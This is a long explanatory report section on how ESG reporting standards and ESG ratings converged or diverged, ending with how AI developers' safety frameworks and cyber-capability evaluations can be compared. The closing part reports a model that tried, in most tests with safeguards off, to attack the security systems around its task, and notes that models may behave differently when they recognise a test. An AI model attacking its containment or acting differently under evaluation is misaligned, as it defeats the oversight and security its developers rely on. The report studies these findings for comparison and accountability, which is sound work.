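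The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members supervise more than 95 per cent of the world's securities markets, pushed in the same direction. It set up a task force on sustainable finance in 2020 and in 2021 explained what it wanted from a new board under the IFRS Foundation. IOSCO can't order companies to report, but its members can require it in their own markets. According to the CDSB, IOSCO's experts also supported a working group that spent six months combining the existing material into prototype standards. The group included staff from the CDSB, the TCFD, the Value Reporting Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the international accounting board.

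In November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The CDSB and the Value Reporting Foundation joined it in 2022 and brought much of their staff and intellectual property. The board could work quickly because so much of the content already existed. It published two drafts in March 2022, received more than 1,300 comment letters, and issued the final standards in June 2023.

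The first standard, IFRS S1, requires a company to disclose the sustainability risks and opportunities that could affect its prospects. Companies must consider SASB's topics for their industry but need not report on all of them. The second, IFRS S2, covers climate and follows the TCFD's four headings. It requires figures for three "scopes" of greenhouse gas emissions: those from the company's own operations, those from the energy it buys, and those of its suppliers and customers. In their first year, companies can leave out the third scope and all topics other than climate.

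IOSCO endorsed both standards in July 2023 and called on its roughly 130 member jurisdictions to adopt or use them. IFRS S2 had incorporated the TCFD's recommendations, and the TCFD handed the job of monitoring companies' climate reports to the ISSB.

GRI and CDP stayed independent. CDP mainly runs a data platform, which can collect answers under whichever standard prevails. GRI stayed out because it writes for different readers and applies the other test of materiality, whereas the organisations that merged already broadly agreed on their audience. GRI has cooperated with the ISSB since 2022, and in May 2026 the two agreed to look for more disclosures they could share.

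Those readers also had the most influence over the result. According to Gadinis and Fregoni, institutional investors, large companies and professional firms participated heavily in the ISSB's consultations, while civil society, labour groups and countries of the Global South participated less.

### What adoption means in practice

The ISSB's standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. The IFRS Foundation (2026) reports that more than 45 jurisdictions are "using" the standards, up from 36 in June 2025 (IFRS Foundation, 2025). S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) found that 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards by July 2026, some of them only for voluntary use, and 11 more planned to. Together these make 46, so the foundation probably counts jurisdictions that are still preparing to adopt the standards as "using" them. According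 to the foundation, companies in only 18 jurisdictions will be issuing reports by 2027.

Most of the governments profiled so far plan to adopt the standards in full, though some governments adjust them to fit the local market or to give companies more time. XBRL International's *Global adoption map shows ISSB Standards gaining ground* (2025) described 17 jurisdictions for which the foundation had published full profiles. Fourteen aimed to adopt the standards in full, two wanted only the climate disclosures, and one was more selective. A government that adopts the standards in full still decides which companies must report, when they start, and whether an outsider has to check their reports. The examples below come from Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026) and describe the position in July 2026.

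| Jurisdiction | Standards | Who reports, and the first mandatory period | Required assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Local version of the ISSB's | Companies above certain sizes, from January 2025 | Limited, moving to reasonable |
| Mexico | The ISSB's own | Issuers of securities outside finance and government, from January 2025 | Limited from 2026, moving to reasonable |
| Japan | Local version | Companies on Tokyo's main market worth at least 1 trillion yen, from April 2026 | None proposed |
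| Bolivia | The ISSB's own | All businesses, from January 2027 | None proposed |
| Brazil | Local version | Listed companies, which must report or explain why not, from January 2027 | Reasonable, for companies that report |
| EU | Its own | Companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, from January 2027 | Limited |

An investor can expect reports from Australia and Japan to cover similar topics in similar terms, but Australian law requires outside assurance of the report and Japanese law so far does not. In Brazil, one company may report while a competitor only explains why it did not.

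During 2026 some governments relaxed their reporting requirements while others expanded them. Brazil was the first country to announce that it would adopt the standards, and had planned to make them mandatory for listed companies from January 2026. In June its securities regulator switched to "comply or explain" so that companies could weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs. A month later South Korea widened its own rules. From 2028 they will cover listed companies with assets of at least 10 trillion won, down from 30 trillion in an earlier plan. The government argued that the conflict in the Middle East and its effect on energy prices had made climate and energy risks more urgent.

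New Zealand offers clearer evidence of convergence, because it already had a climate standard that worked. It has proposed replacing that standard with IFRS S2, largely because investors treat Australia and New Zealand as one market and want to compare companies across it. It still plans some local modifications.

### The EU and US retreats

When the EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive in 2022, many observers expected it to set the world's standard. The directive applied to foreign companies with enough business in Europe, and multinationals often find it simpler to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Gadinis and Fregoni explain that the directive did not become the world's standard because European companies and governments began to worry about competitiveness, and the EU cut it back.

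The cuts took effect in March 2026 and removed most of the companies that the directive had covered. The EU also dropped the option of later moving from limited to reasonable assurance. In July the Commission adopted simplified reporting standards that are more compatible with the ISSB's. For example, companies may use the ISSB's industry guidance when they report on matters specific to their own business. But the EU kept double materiality, so a European Brackwater above the new size threshold would still have to report on the farmers, while a smaller one would no longer have to report at all.

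The United States went further. Its Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 that drew on the TCFD's work, but lawsuits held it up and it never took effect. A year later, after a change of leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court. An appeals court then declined to settle the matter, leaving the rule's fate to the agency, as ESG Today's *SEC Launches Formal Process to Rescind Corporate Climate Reporting Rules* recounts. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it exceeded the agency's powers and was bad policy. The public had until August 3 to comment.

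The SEC argued that rescission would restore "a materiality-focused approach", which suggests that a purely financial test may not be enough to win over American regulators. According to ESG Today, the SEC had also warned in 2025 that it might stop accepting foreign companies' accounts under IFRS accounting standards, because it thought the ISSB was distracting the IFRS Foundation from accounting. The foundation replied that the ISSB and its accounting board operate and raise money separately.

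California has partly filled the gap. One of its laws required large companies that do business in the state to report emissions from their operations and purchased energy from November 2026, and emissions from their suppliers and customers from 2027. A court has suspended a second law, on climate-related financial risk. Companies may use IFRS S2 for their climate reports, so the ISSB's standard has a role in the US even without federal support.

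Gadinis and Fregoni argue that the retreats helped the ISSB by leaving it as the only workable basis for a global standard. Their argument is convincing about which standard governments will choose, but less so about whether they will make reporting compulsory. Brazil loosened its rules after the EU and the US complained about costs, and other governments can adopt the ISSB's text while also borrowing the arguments against making it compulsory.

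### ISSA 5000 and the checking of reports

In November 2024, the IAASB, which wrote the general assurance standard ISAE 3000, published ISSA 5000, a standard for how outsiders should check sustainability reports. A common reporting standard does not specify this. ISSA 5000 applies to reports for periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, although practitioners could use it earlier. National standard setters decide whether to adopt it, and Australia has issued a local version.

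ISSA 5000 covers both limited and reasonable assurance. Practitioners who are not accountants may use it if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. It works with any suitable reporting criteria, including those of the ISSB, the EU and GRI.

This flexibility let the IAASB write one assurance standard while the dispute over materiality continued, but it also limits what the standard can achieve. If Brackwater prepared one report under the ISSB's standards and another under the EU's, and hired the same firm to check both under ISSA 5000, both could receive a clean conclusion even though only the EU report would mention the farmers. The standard also leaves governments to choose the level of assurance, and their choices range from none to reasonable. ISSA 5000 should make the checking more consistent, but it is too new for anyone to know by how much.

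### Merger, common baseline and legal mandate

Standards can converge in three ways. In a merger, the organisations behind competing standards combine and maintain one set. With a common baseline, everyone adopts the same minimum and each jurisdiction may add to it. With a legal mandate, a government requires companies to use a particular standard. All three have happened in ESG reporting, with very different degrees of success.

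The merger achieved the most consolidation, though it covered only the standards written for investors. The ISSB now handles the work of four of the six frameworks, and the retreats of 2025 and 2026 have not split that work up again. The ISSB has enough money to continue until 2031.

A common baseline exists, but it is incomplete. Under a Swiss proposal, large companies could use either the EU's standards or an equivalent that includes double materiality, such as the ISSB's standards topped up with GRI's. Investors would get the same core information from a Swiss company as from a Mexican one, and other readers would get more. China has also based its national standards on the ISSB's, and Gadinis and Fregoni expect it to add some reporting on companies' wider effects. Additions like these leave the baseline intact, but several governments have weakened it, for example by postponing every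 topic except climate or by letting companies explain why they have not reported.

Legal mandates are the weakest part of the consolidation. Each country sets its own, covering different companies, and they have proved easy to scale back. The ISSB cannot enforce its standards, so a company must report only for as long as its own government requires it.

Some of the old fragmentation therefore survives in the split between financial and double materiality, and rating agencies still disagree about the same company. National versions of the common standard have added a newer kind of fragmentation. Samans warned that regulators who went their own way could recreate the confusion their rules were meant to end, and regulators now treat this as a practical problem. In July 2026 officials from adopting jurisdictions met in London to discuss "passporting", according to the IFRS Foundation's *Meeting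 summary* (2026). A country that offered passporting would let foreign companies and their local subsidiaries meet its rules with a report that follows the ISSB's original text. The officials also discussed how companies should state their compliance when local changes apply, since readers may otherwise assume that two reports follow the same version of the standard when they don't.

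## Why ESG ratings of the same company disagree

An investor can test whether ESG ratings are comparable by looking up two agencies' ratings of one company in the same year. Any difference must come from the agencies, because the company is the same. Credit ratings nearly match across agencies, but ESG ratings differ much more.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies (KLD, Moody's ESG, MSCI, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics) gave the same 924 companies in 2014. Because the agencies use different scales, the researchers converted the ratings to a common one before calculating the correlation between each pair of agencies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies gave every company the same converted rating, and 0 would mean no linear relationship between their ratings. The 15 correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged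 0.54. Other agencies gave below-average ratings to some companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth.

Berg and colleagues put the correlation between agencies' credit ratings at 0.99, which they calculated from 1990s data after converting letter grades to whole numbers. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* comparison that implies correlations of about 0.91 for credit ratings and 0.36 for ESG ratings. Credit ratings agree much more closely than ESG ratings on either set of figures.

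Credit rating agencies all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, and can later check whether it did. ESG raters have no such single outcome to estimate or check, so Berg (2025) expects their disagreement to persist.

The choice of rating agency can affect what a company pays to borrow. Crown Holdings, a packaging company, took out a loan whose interest rate changes by 0.025 percentage points for each notch its Sustainalytics rating moves. If the contract had used MSCI's rating instead, Crown might have paid a different rate for the same conduct.

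### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources. Agencies differ in *scope* when one includes a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They differ in *measurement* when they assess the same topic with different indicators, for example when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits. They differ in *weight* when they disagree about how much each topic should count.

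Suppose Rater A gives a company 80 for emissions and 60 for labour practices and weights them equally, for an overall rating of 70. Rater B gives the same company 50 for emissions, 60 for labour practices and 20 for lobbying, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. B's overall rating is 20 + 18 + 6 = 44, which is 26 points lower than A's.

One way to explain the gap is to change A's rating one step at a time until it matches B's. Replacing A's emissions score with B's lowers the rating from 70 to 55, so measurement accounts for 15 points. Adding lobbying at B's weight of 0.3, with emissions and labour sharing the other 0.7 equally, lowers it to 44.5, so scope accounts for 10.5 points. Changing the weights on emissions and labour from 0.35 each to B's 0.4 and 0.3 lowers it to 44, so weight accounts for the last 0.5 points.

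The split depends on the order of the changes:

| Source | Points if measurement changes first, then scope, then weight | Points if scope changes first, then weight, then measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 15 | 12 |
| Scope | 10.5 | 15 |
| Weight | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 26 | 26 |

In the second order, scope becomes the largest source of the disagreement. Weight's contribution becomes negative because B puts more weight on emissions, and A's emissions score is still high at that stage.

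### Why measurement accounts for most of the disagreement

Berg and colleagues did this for real ratings without fully knowing the agencies' formulas. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 topics and averaged each agency's indicators within each topic. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. The resulting weighted sums explained between 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

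"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" divides the disagreement between each pair of agencies into measurement, scope and weight. To avoid choosing an order in which to separate these causes, it compares the two agencies on their shared topics using one set of weights fitted to both, and counts the remaining difference as measurement. It attributes differences from topics that only one agency covers to scope, and whatever is left to weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent. These are shares of the variance in the gap between two agencies' ratings across all the companies, so they do not describe the gap for any particular company.

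Individual pairs of raters varied widely around these averages. Measurement accounted for 79 per cent of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, but only 17 per cent of that between KLD and MSCI. MSCI had bought KLD in 2010, so the two probably drew on similar data.

The finding that weight matters little is the most secure of the three results. With another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little. Measurement remained the largest source of disagreement when the researchers used data from 2017, and its share rose to 60 per cent when they sorted the indicators by SASB's topics instead of their own.

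The line between measurement and scope also depends on how broadly each topic is defined. Sustainalytics had 21 indicators for "supply chain" and S&P Global had three, so the two may have examined quite different things under the same heading. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope.

Rating agencies can measure different things under the same heading, such as water. Sustainalytics had an indicator for water intensity, meaning how much water a company uses for its size, while MSCI had one for how a company manages water stress. Brackwater, the invented drinks company from the previous section, could score well on the first if its plants were efficient and badly on the second because one of them drains a dry valley. Water scores had an average correlation of only 0.36 across pairs of agencies.

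Broad headings cannot explain all of the disagreement, because agencies also differed on matters of public record. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.59 on whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board, which should be easy to establish.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from an agency's general opinion of a company. An agency that scored a company highly on one topic tended to score that company highly on others. This "rater effect" explained about 15 per cent of the variation in topic scores, after the researchers allowed for the company and the topic. One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to companies, not topics, so an analyst's overall impression of a company affects all its scores. Another is that some agencies give a low score whenever a company leaves a question blank.

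The rater effect complicates the remedy of averaging several ratings, because averaging reduces random errors and an agency's consistently favourable view of a company is not random. Investors surveyed for *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026) already used six providers on average, whereas investors typically rely on two or three credit agencies.

### Different peer groups

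Kim and colleagues add a source of disagreement that the three-way split does not separate out. Most agencies grade companies relative to others in their industry, so a rating depends partly on which companies the agency chooses for comparison. Refinitiv grouped British American Tobacco with food and drink companies, while MSCI grouped it with tobacco companies. S&P Global also had a tobacco group, but in 2014 it contained nine companies, compared with 36 in MSCI's. Two agencies could therefore record identical emissions for a company and still give it different scores.

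Kim and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in a simulation using indicators for which both Refinitiv and S&P Global supplied raw figures. This removed differences in scope and weight. When the raw figures were also close, industry classification and peer groups accounted for about 30 per cent of the simulated disagreement between industry averages. When the raw figures differed a lot, classification and peer groups had about half as large an effect as measurement. The simulation covers only two agencies, but it suggests that ratings would still disagree somewhat even if a standard fixed both the topics and the indicators.

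### More disclosure, more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that companies that disclosed more received more divergent ESG ratings. The same company's ratings also tended to diverge further when it began to disclose more. The study covered 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (whose ratings later became Refinitiv's), along with Bloomberg's scores for how much each company disclosed.

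Their explanation is that agencies fill gaps in company reporting in similar ways. If most companies in an industry report on an important topic and one does not, every agency is likely to assume the worst about that company. If few companies report on a minor topic, every agency is likely to assume average performance. Once a company publishes a figure, each agency has to decide whether it is good. Suppose Brackwater reports four injuries per million hours worked. One agency may give it a high score because its rate was six the year before, while another gives it a low score because a rival's rate is three.

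Companies that disclose more could be harder to rate for other reasons, such as complexity. The researchers therefore studied what happened when countries or stock exchanges made ESG disclosure mandatory at different times. Disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to others, which makes it more likely that disclosure itself increases disagreement.

The agencies disagreed more about outcomes, such as the percentage of women a company employs, than about inputs, such as whether it has a diversity policy. Christensen and colleagues worry that this could encourage agencies to focus on inputs. If so, pressure to agree could make ratings less useful, because a company can adopt a policy without changing anything else.

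Christensen and colleagues found the effect mainly in environmental and social ratings. They suggest that governance is different because investors have debated it for decades and many countries have written codes for it. That explanation looks doubtful because *Aggregate Confusion* found the lowest average correlation in governance ratings, at 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental and 0.42 for social ratings.

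The form of disclosure may matter as well as the amount. Christensen and colleagues mention a working paper by Kimbrough, Wang and Wei in which two agencies disagreed less about companies that had a GRI report. In a 2025 analysis of large US companies by Shimamura and colleagues, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing ESG Disclosure Quality in Accounting* (2026), clearer reports were linked to closer ratings. Standardised reports might therefore reduce disagreement even if longer ones increase it. Christensen and colleagues' data end seven years before the ISSB issued its standards, so they cannot show whether those standards reduce disagreement.

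### Whether the gap has narrowed

There is little sign that disagreement between ESG ratings has narrowed. Christensen and colleagues found that it grew between 2004 and 2016. Kim and colleagues followed 1,742 companies and four agencies from 2013 to 2019 and found it fairly stable, with a slight fall in the disagreement between industry averages.

More recent publications still describe wide disagreement, but several rely on old data. Pfaff and Utermarck wrote in March 2026 that correlations between agencies are typically low, and cited *Aggregate Confusion* for the divergence. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the correlation range of 0.38 to 0.71 from *Aggregate Confusion*, which describes ratings from 2014. *ESG Rating Divergence and their Predictive Power for Carbon Emissions* also finds significant divergence,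 using newer evidence on 478 companies that were in a major European share index in February 2025. But it does not repeat the six-agency comparison, so it cannot show whether disagreement has grown or shrunk.

None of these studies tests the effect of the ISSB's standards, which few companies have used for long. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy ERM, 77 per cent of companies wanted agencies to align their methods with the leading reporting standards, according to Altiorem's *Rate the raters series*. Alignment would probably narrow differences in scope. It would do less to reduce differences in measurement, since two agencies can read the same injury figure in a standardised report and disagree about whether it is good.

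A common list of topics is therefore only a first step towards comparable results, in AI testing as well as in ESG ratings.

### When agencies have good reason to disagree

Disagreement between ratings can be a sign that investors are getting more information, according to Azarmsa and Shapiro. *The Market for ESG Ratings* models two agencies that have limited resources and can each examine environmental performance, social performance or both. If each specialises in a different one, their ratings differ because they measure different things, and together they give investors the most information. If both agencies examine both, their ratings are more alike but each is less precise.

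Competition can push agencies towards the worse arrangement. An investor who buys shares only after good news on both subjects has little use for an environmental rating alone, so each agency has a reason to cover both. Greenwashing strengthens that incentive, because sceptical investors want good news on more subjects before they invest. Azarmsa and Shapiro conclude that regulators should not make reducing disagreement a goal in itself.

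Azarmsa and Shapiro's argument is a good defence of differences in scope but a weaker one of differences in measurement. Scope accounts for only 38 per cent of the disagreement in *Aggregate Confusion*, and they accept that noisy data and inconsistent procedures also make ratings diverge. Berg and colleagues similarly think agencies may legitimately disagree about which topics matter, since investors do too, but see a problem when agencies report different values for the same thing.

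In the worked example, if both raters published their scores and weights, an investor who did not care about lobbying could drop it and weight emissions and labour equally. A's rating would still be 70 and B's would rise to 55. The remaining 15-point gap comes entirely from the emissions scores, and changing the topics or weights would not show which score was right.

Some disagreement can't be defended this way. HKU Business School's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* describes a study in which an agency gave higher ratings to companies that shared its owners. The study covered only that agency, in the early years of the market. Companies are less likely to cause disagreement by shopping around for a lenient agency, because investors, rather than the rated companies, usually pay for ESG ratings.

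Even so, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves. They argue that standardisation would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it. Berg favours standardising what companies disclose and leaving rating agencies free to interpret it.

### The EU's rules for rating agencies

The EU similarly requires agencies to explain their methods without imposing a common one. Since July 2, 2026, generally only regulated providers may offer ESG ratings in the EU, according to the FMA, Austria's financial regulator. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises them directly. Agencies already in the market had until November 2 to apply for authorisation, according to the law firm Linklaters, and may keep operating until ESMA decides. Small agencies need only register at first, under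 a three-year transition.

Detailed rules followed at the end of July. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) explains that they specify what agencies must disclose about their ratings and how they must separate rating from their other business. ESMA had softened some requirements during drafting. For example, according to CMS's *ESMA Final Report on ESG Ratings Technical Standards*, it asked agencies to describe the split between financial risk and impact on the world instead of giving it as numbers, as first proposed.

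These disclosures should help investors see differences in scope and weight, but a description of a method may not show why two agencies scored the same emissions differently. In 2022, Berg and colleagues suggested a stronger requirement, under which agencies would keep their own methods but map their data to a common set of topics. An investor could then see that Raters A and B agree about labour but disagree about emissions, and could replace one agency's emissions score with another's.

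## Whether AI safety claims can be compared today

Even if two AI developers each truthfully report that a new model is below the company's own danger threshold, a reader may not be able to tell which model is safer. The three sources of disagreement in ESG ratings also occur in AI safety claims. Developers track different dangers (scope), test for the same danger in different ways (measurement), and disagree about how much each result should count (weight).

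### Different dangers and different thresholds

A developer's safety framework sets out the dangers the company tracks, the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and what the company will do if a model acquires them. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, and automated research. It has no formal threshold for hacking, although Anthropic does test its models' hacking ability. If OpenAI announced that a model was below every threshold in its framework, the announcement would therefore cover hacking,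 but the same announcement from Anthropic would not.

Where two frameworks cover the same danger, they can define the threshold differently. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add by helping attackers. A model that made thousands of mediocre criminals slightly more effective could therefore reach Google DeepMind's threshold without coming near OpenAI's.

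The thresholds for automated research are even further apart. One test for OpenAI's Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold is a substantial acceleration over historical rates, with no number given, while Anthropic's early-warning threshold appears to be a doubling of the pace. A company whose research had sped up threefold would therefore be past Anthropic's threshold and possibly well short of OpenAI's Critical level, though it might have reached OpenAI's lower "High" level.

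Even with a numerical threshold, a developer and an outside evaluator can describe the same company's position differently. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's risk report put the central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

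The consequences of crossing a threshold vary too. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, so it increased testing of its safeguards and security and delayed parts of the model's development and release. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. By then OpenAI believed the safeguards were good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities initially limited to a group of testers. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a threshold needs an internal review of its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to pausing on its own, and relies more on published risk reports. Each of the three companies decides whether its own response is sufficient.

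### How the number of attempts changes a result

Two tests of the same danger against the same threshold can give different results because they measure it differently. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 per cent for ten attempts and 92 per cent for fifty.

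Suppose the developer's policy treats a model as dangerous if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of completing the task. Even if two testers are honest and make no mistakes, one who allows ten attempts will place the model below the threshold, and one who allows fifty will place it above. The result changes at the fourteenth attempt.

Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, has this problem. Its policy forbids releasing a model that completes more than twelve of twenty network-intrusion tasks, but it doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets at each task. If Tern had a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it would complete about eight tasks on average with ten attempts at each, and about eighteen with fifty. The tester's choice of how many attempts to allow could therefore determine whether releasing Tern would breach the policy.

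The better choice depends on the attacker the policy is meant to stop. Fifty attempts would be realistic for a criminal who can run the model cheaply and retry after each failure, but one attempt would be more realistic if the first failure set off an alarm.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average of 5 per cent could also come from a model that always completes one task out of twenty and always fails the other nineteen, in which case extra attempts would not help. A reader therefore needs the results for each task to convert an average success rate into an "at least once" rate.

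Published results include both average success rates and counts of challenges solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent for Astra on one set of hacking tests, up from 27 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set, Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The second result may be higher partly because counting any challenge solved once is more generous than averaging.

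Testers also limit how long each attempt can last, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so its score was probably lower than a better-funded attacker could have achieved. The institute also estimates "time horizons", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate assumed 80 per cent reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A time horizon quoted without its reliability level and token limit would be hard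 to compare with any other.

### Tools, safeguards and model versions

OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra came from the version available through Daybreak Blue, its restricted programme for cyber defenders. The ordinary version refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing a model with its safeguards off better shows what someone who stole it could do, while testing it with them on better shows what an ordinary customer could do. A headline score may not show whether the safeguards were on.

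The model's name doesn't always identify which version was tested either. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview the institute tested completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would show a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that the older one had failed, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

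A model's training data sometimes includes the answers to a test. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had reached Astra in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, but its perfect score on the old one is a weak basis for comparing it with a model trained before those answers were available.

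Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI. If one model recognises tests more often than another, the two may score the same but behave differently in use.

### When a safer model is also more dangerous

Weighting matters less in safety frameworks than in ESG ratings, because a framework usually has a separate threshold for each danger and no overall score. It becomes important when someone claims that one model is safer than another.

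Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it seems to behave better. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Someone worried mainly about a model acting on its own might therefore call Astra safer, but someone worried about theft might prefer Sol, because a thief could remove the safeguards and would gain a less capable hacking tool. Public scorecards settle such questions by how they average their grades, but a company can lead its press release with whichever result looks better.

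### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute avoids some of these problems by running the same tests on several developers' models. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Fully taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

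The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of a test attack, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and the institute judged the two models' abilities to be similar. A customer could not have made that comparison from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own announcements, because each company chooses its own tests.

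The comparison is less exact for older models. Mythos, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Some earlier models got only five runs at that length, and the oldest never had more than 10 million tokens. The network also had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

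A range also stops being useful for comparison once the best models can all beat it. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no deliberately planted way in.

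The results appeared on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main figures.

| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models both had perfect success rates, so the range can distinguish them only by time and cost. The newer model was much faster and cheaper. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

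The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and switched off the cyber safeguards of all three models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to say how the model would do against a real company, but the ranking of the three models should still hold if they all had the same head start.

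The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. This outside test is directly relevant to the company's own threshold because Zero Energy is a hardened target and the models had to find their own way in. But the December results cover only OpenAI's models, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether Astra is more dangerous at hacking than the latest model from Anthropic or Google.

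### What outside assessors can see and publish

Many other risks have no common test, so readers have to rely on assessors working inside the companies. The terms of that work differ between Anthropic and OpenAI, and among OpenAI's four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and, for OpenAI, also on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

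| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | "Employee-like" use of internal tools and systems | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with confidential details open to redaction |
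| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers work at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
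| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | Nothing about internal-only models, and other details open to redaction |

METR had different access and a different job with each developer. If both developers said that METR had assessed them, the statements would be true but not comparable.

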